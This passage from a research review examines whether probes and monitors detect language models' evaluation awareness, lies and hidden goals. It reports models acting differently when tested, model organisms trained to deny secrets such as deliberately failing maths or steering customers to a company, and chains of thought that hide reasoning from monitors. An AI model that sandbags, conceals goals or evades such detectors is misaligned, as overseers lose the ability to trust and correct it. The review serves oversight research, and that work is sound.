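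When Devbunova trained a second probe on data that included both formats in both classes, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. It also labelled all the conversational test items as evaluation, which the first probe never did. Devbunova concludes that the second probe had learned the context. But each of those items was only the opening line of a dialogue from the MuTual test, and may contain nothing that reveals a test. The 100% score suggests that the probe detected the dataset, or some other trait of its sentences.

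Results also depend on the prompts used to build the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing ordinary use, then put each of the 36 combinations around identical task text. For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the announcement of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher who tried one combination could therefore conclude either that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware. Earlier studies had reported opposite trends.

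Noël estimates that only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from stable differences between the models. Most of the rest depended on how particular models responded to particular prompts, so adding test questions wouldn't help much. Noël also found that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test questions looked so different from the user requests.

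Heidari and colleagues argue that their probe is unlikely to depend on wording because the prompts in each of their 16 pairs had the same style and topic. But MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length, so even a direction built from well-matched prompts can separate them by one of those features. These results show that separating test prompts from ordinary ones is poor evidence that a probe has detected a model recognising a test, not that models fail to recognise tests.

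### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Better evidence would require knowing whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. The prompt's source isn't enough to establish this, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and a WildChat user may have been testing the model. Asking the model afterwards isn't enough either, because the question could make the model recognise a test it hadn't noticed before.

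Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers in that situation. Further training removed discussion of tests and of the symbol from the chain of thought. They then used the symbol as a label to check what interpretability methods recover.

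When the system prompt identified the model as one of this family, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test, and 14.8% of answers to WildChat prompts. Adding that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Adding that it was not an evaluation cut the MMLU figure to 0.1%, so the symbol didn't depend only on the multiple-choice layout. But telling the model that it was in ordinary deployment left the MMLU figure at 98.3%.

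The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model had written that the prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not where it had remarked that someone might be testing its intentions (−0.09). Developers most need to detect this second kind of awareness, because it matters more for safety tests, but the symbol is a poor indicator of it. The model still mentioned test questions in up to 20% of its chains of thought on some benchmarks.

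Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. They built ten linear probes on the original Qwen model, so the probes had no information about what the symbol meant. They also tried the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words, and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method just before the chain of thought began.

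| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these modest medians are too high. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle. Choosing the best of ten probes and the best of 22 lens versions by their scores on these same prompts also inflates the probe and lens results.

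Another probe used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Hua and others, which Heidari and colleagues had also used. Its AUROC on WildChat was 0.477, no better than guessing. But steering several layers along the probe's direction raised the rate of the symbol on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. The direction gave some control but couldn't predict which prompts the model would treat as tests, whereas in most of the steering experiments above, researchers could detect a property more easily than control it.

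The weak detection would be less worrying if fine-tuning changed how the model represents tests, because methods built on the original version might then read the wrong directions. But detection should have been easy in one respect, since the model relied mainly on conspicuous signs of a test question. The results come from one trained model, but they are direct evidence that current readouts can miss a model's recognition of a test even when it affects the output.

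### What system cards report

Developers publish the results of their own tests in reports called system cards, and most of the figures on evaluation awareness count only what models write. These counts can mislead, as in a case Donnelly and colleagues cite from the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Spontaneous mentions alone would have made the newer model seem less aware. The later answers show that it was better at telling tests apart from ordinary use, though they don't show what either model had recognised during the test.

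Anthropic also inhibited Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the system card, this modestly increased some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. The steering made the model write less about tests but had little effect on awareness it didn't state. To explain the increase, Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it doesn't think it is being tested, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, including in ordinary use.

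For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded are "significant, and not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra also took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown awareness in its text, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.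 This check can't rule out that Astra recognised the simulation more often without writing it down.

Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It considers the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere, partly because of this awareness.

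The written record is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did, or why, from what the monitor can read. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but in standard tests without such instructions, a monitor that read only the chain of thought also did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

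OpenAI attributes most of the gap in the standard tests to shorter chains of thought that leave out information the monitor needs. With longer chains, the gap largely closed in several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra can also complete much harder tasks than earlier models without any chain of thought, so it needs to write less reasoning that a monitor could read. Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern within the R1 family, where a probe could predict larger models' answers earlier.

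OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations as an alternative. To detect evaluation awareness, such a monitor would have to work when the text doesn't mention a test. On one of Donnelly and colleagues' four sets of prompts, none of the three methods did reliably better than chance.

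## Lies and hidden goals

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model making it believes to be false. By this definition, a model that leaves something out of its reasoning hasn't necessarily lied. The definition also makes a lie detector harder to test than a truth probe. Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but to label it a lie they also have to establish what the model believes.

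Suppose someone asks a model which country Bissau is in. The right answer is Guinea-Bissau.

| | The model believes Guinea-Bissau | The model believes Congo |
|---|---|---|
| It answers "Guinea-Bissau" | Honest and right | Right, but against its own belief |
| It answers "Congo" | Lie | Sincere falsehood |

A truth probe has to distinguish true answers from false ones, while a lie detector has to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, even when the model gives the same false answer word for word.

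### Why labelled lies are hard to find

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus mainly on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an aim. Much of what looks like deception in a language model could be something simpler.

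Apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent concludes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a less obvious case, a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This fools the monitor, but the model may only have learned to use harsher wording out of habit. To find out, researchers would have to vary the circumstances, including what the target seems to believe, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

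Another possibility is that the model is writing fiction. Most chat models are honest by default, so researchers often put them in invented scenarios that encourage lying. In one prompt from MASK, the honesty test that Heidari and colleagues used, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether the documents in its care are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as a scene, with descriptions of its posture and voice. The answer contradicts facts in the prompt, so MASK would count it as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

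A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini accepted the claim, it was sincere but wrong when it said "I am Qwen". Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen worked less well, which suggests that it wasn't just stubbornly following instructions. With the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when invited to stop roleplaying.

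These cases reflect a general problem with inferring beliefs. An observer who knows any two of what an agent believes, wants and does can usually guess the third. A dog that heads for the kitchen presumably wants food, so it must believe there is food there. A language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt. In an ordinary conversation, its only actions are further statements, so when two of them conflict, nothing outside the text shows which one it believes.

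### Verifying a belief

To detect lies rather than deception, researchers don't need to prove intent, but they still need to know what the model believes. They can look for a belief in the chain of thought or try to train one into the model. Smith and colleagues think both methods are useful but doubt that they solve the problem. If researchers label a response as a lie only when the chain of thought contains an admission, a detector that just recognises written admissions will get a perfect score. If they train in a belief, they still have to check that the model has accepted it, which is harder the better the model hides it.

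Cooney and colleagues describe the problem of testing lie detectors as circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method already catches. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and 60 of them can be identified from its chain of thought. If a new detector catches 55 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40, the testers will measure a success rate of 92% and have no way to tell that the real rate is 60%.

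Researchers can get some independent evidence about a model's hidden beliefs from tasks that depend on those beliefs but don't ask about them. For example, a model that secretly believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. Cooney and colleagues combined this kind of check with evidence from the chain of thought.

### Early results and doubtful labels

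The best-known early result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from matched prompts that instructed a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, so the cut-off should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all these responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on a roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must therefore have raised the cut-off,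 so the original one had flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, it found that both this probe design and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions had balanced accuracy near chance in many settings.

Some of the benchmark's labels are questionable. In one part, the prompt pressures a model to withhold the correct answer to a question about hazardous science. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers differed from the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. On an earlier version of these questions, Smith and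 colleagues saw Gemma 3 27B give a wrong letter and then tell the user that it had done so deliberately, which makes it doubtful that the answer was meant to deceive.

Label errors on this scale can't produce near-chance results by themselves. If 34% of the responses labeled as lies weren't lies and all the honest labels were right, a perfect detector would still have a balanced accuracy of 83%. But the errors do make it harder to tell how much of the failure is due to the detector.

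### Thirteen models with secrets

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably even before it is trained as a model organism. It claimed to have four hidden traits that it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

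The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms of their own, covering seven secrets, on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One organism assumes the user is a woman. Another invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and a third deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. To make each one, the researchers described the secret in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, and had another model tidy them up. They then fine-tuned the original model on these responses without the prompt. The organisms discuss the secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

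Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. They also tested two of the secrets on new tasks. The organisms with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The training had evidently taught these models more than a fixed denial. It is less certain that the belief is active when the models deny it, because the main evidence is their chain of thought, which the fine-tuning data had taught them to write that way. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect what the model computes internally.

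For comparison, they also prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models could answer correctly. They tested three detectors that read activations or output probabilities. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed the Apollo probe, which is named after Apollo Research. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the model's yes or no after the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector classifies the pattern of the model's answer margins on 50 unrelated yes/no questions. The table compares the median results for prompted lies in the original Qwen models with those for lies in the trained organisms.

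| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse, but not for the same reason. When the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt instead of training it into the model, the Apollo probe was still at chance, with an AUROC of 0.68. It evidently can't detect this sort of lie, whether prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the trained version.

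### A strict cut-off and a weak detector

On the trained organisms, the two probes have the same AUROC, but one has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the other is hardly better than guessing. Their cut-offs must explain most of the difference. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions unrelated to hidden goals.

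A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the scores of lies and of honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that their averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 1% of the honest answers catches only about 8.5% of the lies, which gives

balanced accuracy = (0.085 + 0.99) / 2 ≈ 0.54

The best possible cut-off, halfway between the averages, would give a balanced accuracy of 0.68. The Apollo probe's 0.52 is therefore about what a weak detector with a strict cut-off should get, and the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 is close to the maximum. On the same assumptions, the Did-You-Lie probe would have to flag at least 13% of the honest answers to reach 0.65, far more than the intended 1%. Its higher score may therefore come partly from exceeding its target for false positives. These figures are rough, since the medians for AUROC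 and balanced accuracy may come from different organisms.

As with models that always answer YES, a better cut-off would recover only part of the loss, because the ranking got worse too. At an AUROC of 0.75, an honest answer scores above a lie in one pair out of four.

### The judge that reads the reasoning

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. It read each transcript, including the chain of thought, and rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

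The test's design accounts for part of this success. The model organisms had learned to write their secret in their reasoning, and the researchers discarded responses where they hadn't written it. The judge then read the same reasoning that the researchers had used to classify each response as a lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this, and we can learn little from the score about a model that lies without writing about it.

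On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write a separate chain of thought. GPT-5.5 Pro could presumably identify many of their trivia answers as false, but it couldn't tell whether they were lies or mistakes. The Apollo probe scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the same four models. So, at least for prompted lies, activations are most useful when a model doesn't write out reasoning that a judge can read.

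### Training on falsehoods that the transcript reveals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports better results, including on some of the same organisms. It avoids much of the labelling problem during training. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, about half of which end in a statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something earlier in the text. Typically, an assistant answers a question falsely, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant says yes. Any competent model should recognise the second statement as false, so the researchers can use the same labels for every model.

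They then tested whether probes trained this way recognise falsehoods that the transcript doesn't reveal. Their target is slightly broader than a lie in Cooney and colleagues' sense, because it includes the top right cell of the Bissau table, where a statement is true but the model believes it is false.

Their most flexible probe, called axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer, whereas an ordinary linear probe reads one layer and one token. In most tests, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. They compared this with a self-report score, the log probability the model gives to "No" minus the one it gives to "Yes". This answer margin requires no access to activations.

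### Political falsehoods and changed answers

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects, which models developed in China are known to sometimes answer falsely. For five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, they kept only the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deceptiveness. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where the range was 0.61 to 0.80. The self-report score was 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3, so the probes had an advantage over the outputs on Qwen.

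The axial probe's cut-off, set to flag 5% of honest training examples, also worked well outside the training data. With it, the probe caught at least 86% of the false answers from the larger Qwen models, with a false positive rate of at most 4%.

The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the researchers left out the 81% to 92% of each model's answers whose ratings fell in the middle. The remaining honest answers came from at most 22 of the 90 questions for any model, and from only 2 for one of them, so the honest and deceptive groups may differ in subject as well as in honesty. The labels also record whether Claude considered an answer false, so they could count a model as deceptive when it sincerely repeats an official account it learned from its training data. The same models sometimes give truthful answers, so they probably have the relevant information, but this doesn't settle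 what they believe on each question. Using the probe's score to settle it would be circular, because the probe is what is being tested.

The test with changed answers provides better evidence of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and kept those that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then said in the prompt that the answer key marked a different option. The model often switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. The researchers removed its chain of thought, asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and inserted "Yes" as its reply, which is false if the model had switched.

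The axial probe and the self-report score both separated these cases from honest ones almost perfectly in most of the larger models. The probe was clearly better than the self-report score in Qwen3.5-2B and in two of the three Nemotron models. At a cut-off taken from the training data, the probe detected 53% to 97% of the false replies from the larger models, with a false positive rate of 0% to 7%. In the smallest models, the same cut-off also flagged a large share of the honest replies.

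Even here, a probe could do well by detecting only whether the argued answer is correct. A model that gives the same answer ten times is usually right, so most of the switched answers are wrong and most of the others are right. Questions on which the model is consistently wrong and the supposed key is right would separate the two explanations. On those questions, a truth probe should classify the switched answer as true, while a detector of knowing falsehoods should still flag the claim that the key made no difference.

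Smith and colleagues' point about roleplay may also apply to one published example. The model noted that another option was a strong candidate for the real answer but accepted the answer key for the purpose of the exercise, so its argument for the wrong option may have been compliance rather than deceit. The inserted "Yes" is more plausibly a lie, because the model would have chosen differently without the key, however it understood the task. But the researchers wrote that reply, so the test shows that activations register a false statement without showing that the model would have chosen to make it.

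### Denials of a hidden goal

For the third test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used Cooney and colleagues' seven secrets in the newer Qwen model and added an eighth. Their new organism steers some customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and denies doing so. They asked each organism about its own secret and about the others' secrets, so both the lies and the honest answers were denials. They removed the chain of thought before computing the activations. The last two columns show how many lies each method caught at a cut-off that allowed 2% false positives.

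| Secret | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, axial probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms in maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Believes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
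| Believes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The unrounded medians are 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the self-report score. The models deny their secrets, but when asked whether the denial was truthful, they give relatively more probability to "No". This result supports the view that the information is still present in the output scores and is lost only when the model chooses an answer.

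Self-report does far better than the probe on the secrets about gender, but far worse on the model organism that flatters Anthropic researchers. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy by combining a probe with a model's answers, and these results suggest that doing so might help here too.

The Bird Labs organism most directly shows why visible text isn't enough. The researchers compared its denial of the Bird Labs goal with the same denial from another organism that didn't have that goal. The axial probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the two organisms have different fine-tuned weights, which might leave other traces in their activations, and this was the easiest of the eight secrets to detect.

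### The maths organism

The probe largely failed on the organism that underperforms in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has the secret when simply asked about it. In its reasoning, it usually writes that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the others write that they do or know something. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism.

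That explanation is possible, but it risks making the probe impossible to refute. If a high score shows that a lie is detectable and a low score shows that the model held no belief contrary to what it said, no result could count against the probe. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.80 and the self-report score had one of 0.72, so both found information that the probe missed. Cooney and colleagues had also seen that, on nearly all new maths questions, organisms with this secret reasoned about underperforming, although those questions didn't ask the model about itself.

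Hollinsworth and colleagues then had the organism answer a maths question before they asked about its goal, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the example made the model aware of its secret. However, the transcript now contained a wrong answer to a maths question, followed by a denial of getting such questions wrong on purpose, which is closer to the contradictions within a transcript that the probe was trained on. The experiment shows that the probe can detect this lie when the conversation contains evidence of it, but doesn't show that it can detect a belief that only the model has.

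### Comparing the two studies

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since one found weak detection on trained organisms and the other found strong detection on most of the same ones. To compare the results more closely on the seven shared secrets, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probe to the denial itself, with the chain of thought still in the text. They read the Did-You-Lie probe's results for each group off a chart.

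| AUROC | Four secrets about conduct | User's gender | Maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear probes on one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The axial probe clearly outperforms the others except on maths. The middle row shows linear probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on their own data, with ranges covering four layers. These results suggest that a good part of the axial probe's lead comes from reading several layers and many tokens. In the best of the four layers, a linear probe's median was 0.86, which is 0.08 to 0.09 below the axial probe and 0.11 above the Did-You-Lie probe. The 0.11 gap could come from the larger and more varied training data, the questions, or other differences that the researchers haven't separated.

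Some of those differences favour the newer study. Cooney and colleagues averaged over two Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one, which had learned the secrets about gender better. The secret also appears in the chain of thought, which could make the lie easier to detect. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the axial probe averaged only 0.82 on the two gender secrets, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe. It still averaged about 0.91 on the four secrets about conduct, so the improvement there doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

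Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the papers' different measures. Cooney and colleagues' most discouraging figures are balanced accuracies at a cut-off taken from unrelated text. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROCs, which don't depend on a single cut-off. To calculate the share of lies caught in the hidden-goal test, they set each cut-off using the same model organism's honest denials, which an auditor wouldn't be able to identify. Their tests on political questions and changed answers show that a cut-off can carry over from training data, but those tests didn't involve secrets taught by fine-tuning.

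Both studies also kept only lies where the model revealed the secret in its chain of thought. They therefore provide little evidence about lies that a model doesn't reveal there, which developers would most need a probe to detect.

### How much a clean result would prove

Cooney and colleagues think a lie detector could plausibly be one of several tools that help auditors decide where to look, since a moderate signal is enough for that. They think lie detectors are far from being able to support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, for instance that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain goal.

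The newer results don't change that much. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a particular hidden goal, and uses a detector that catches 40% of lies with 2% false positives, close to the median for the axial probe. If the detector doesn't flag the model's denial, the remaining probability is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.064

An unflagged denial lowers the suspicion only from 10% to 6.4%, whereas a flagged one would raise it to about 69%. Such a detector can therefore give an auditor good reason to investigate a model but little reason to clear it. Asking several questions would help only to the extent that the detector's errors on them were independent, and it missed nearly every lie the maths organism told.

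A model can also have a harmful goal without lying about it. Cooney and colleagues think one could probably train a model to pursue a goal it isn't aware of, in which case even an honest answer wouldn't reveal the goal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues from experiments on two small models that safety probes have no conflict to detect when a model sincerely accepts its rationalisation for hostile behaviour.

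## Whether a readout keeps its meaning when the context changes

Levinstein and Herrmann reversed many of a probe's classifications by adding "not" to the test sentences. Changing the context can also reverse them, even when the question and answer stay the same. This matters because researchers usually fit probes on short, simple prompts but want to rely on them elsewhere, such as late in a long conversation or with the one group of users towards whom a model has a hidden goal.

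### A truth direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that yes was right as often as no. They inserted each answer in turn as the model's reply, saved the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then measured how well the probe separated the two:

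margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the total. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe mostly ranks wrong answers above right ones. A conversation that raised or lowered every score by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged.

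With nothing else in the prompt, the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers to new questions. The researchers then put a three-turn exchange before each question. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's scripted replies included the claim that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun. After this exchange, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

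The probe may have learned to identify the expected answer. That is usually the true answer, because developers train chat models to answer truthfully, but on opposite day it is the false one. Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day. To separate truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on questions that appeared both alone and after the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the true answer as true. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would get about half of these examples wrong.

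The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy, no conversation | Gemma's accuracy, after the conversation | Probe's margin, after the conversation |
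|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The labels for the consciousness questions are debatable, since they count "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the readout reversed on them too. Talking with Gemma itself about consciousness had much the same effect as replaying the script. The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, though that model may just be worse at following long conversations.

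Probes changed in a similar way over these conversations whether or not they were fitted with the opposite-day examples. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, was less reliable still. After a long conversation, its directions often did worse than chance even on general facts.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer, and steering Gemma along it made the model say yes more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say yes to the chakra questions less often. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed roughly the same.

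### What could have changed

The conversation may have changed what Gemma believes. Or the probe may have tracked the expected answer all along, in a form that the opposite-day examples did not remove. Or Gemma may hold the same belief but now represent it along a different direction, so the probe no longer measures it.

The scores changed quickly, which is evidence against a change in the model's beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores. They conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing rather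 than any deeper change in its knowledge.

This fits the expected-answer explanation well, because a role largely determines which answer comes next. The explanation also predicts which questions should reverse. Gemma kept answering general questions correctly, and the margin on them stayed positive, but on the conversation's topic both its answers and the margin changed. The refitted probe rules out only a simple version of this explanation, because an instruction to say the opposite may leave the model representing what a sincere speaker would answer, whereas the chakras conversation changes who that speaker is.

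It is harder to test whether the representation moved. The old direction still worked for general facts, so the whole representation can't have rotated, but the part about chakras could have. Training a new probe inside the conversation wouldn't settle the question, because if the scores have reversed, the probe will learn the reversed direction and classify every answer correctly, whether Gemma still represents the true answers as true or now represents the false ones that way. A better test is whether Gemma uses the true answer in a task where nobody asks for it. Lampinen and colleagues did not run such a test. They also read the activations after the answer, so their probing results don't show that the reversed representation affects what Gemma writes.

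In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with tests of this kind. They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and scored false claims that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

Fine-tuning on 300 examples per persona made Llama identify itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the average score of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The model defended these beliefs only 14.2% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them in 34.5% of follow-up questions. The persona still affected the activations. For all 15 characters, beliefs the character would have held scored higher, relative to their scores without the persona, than equally false claims the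 character would have rejected.

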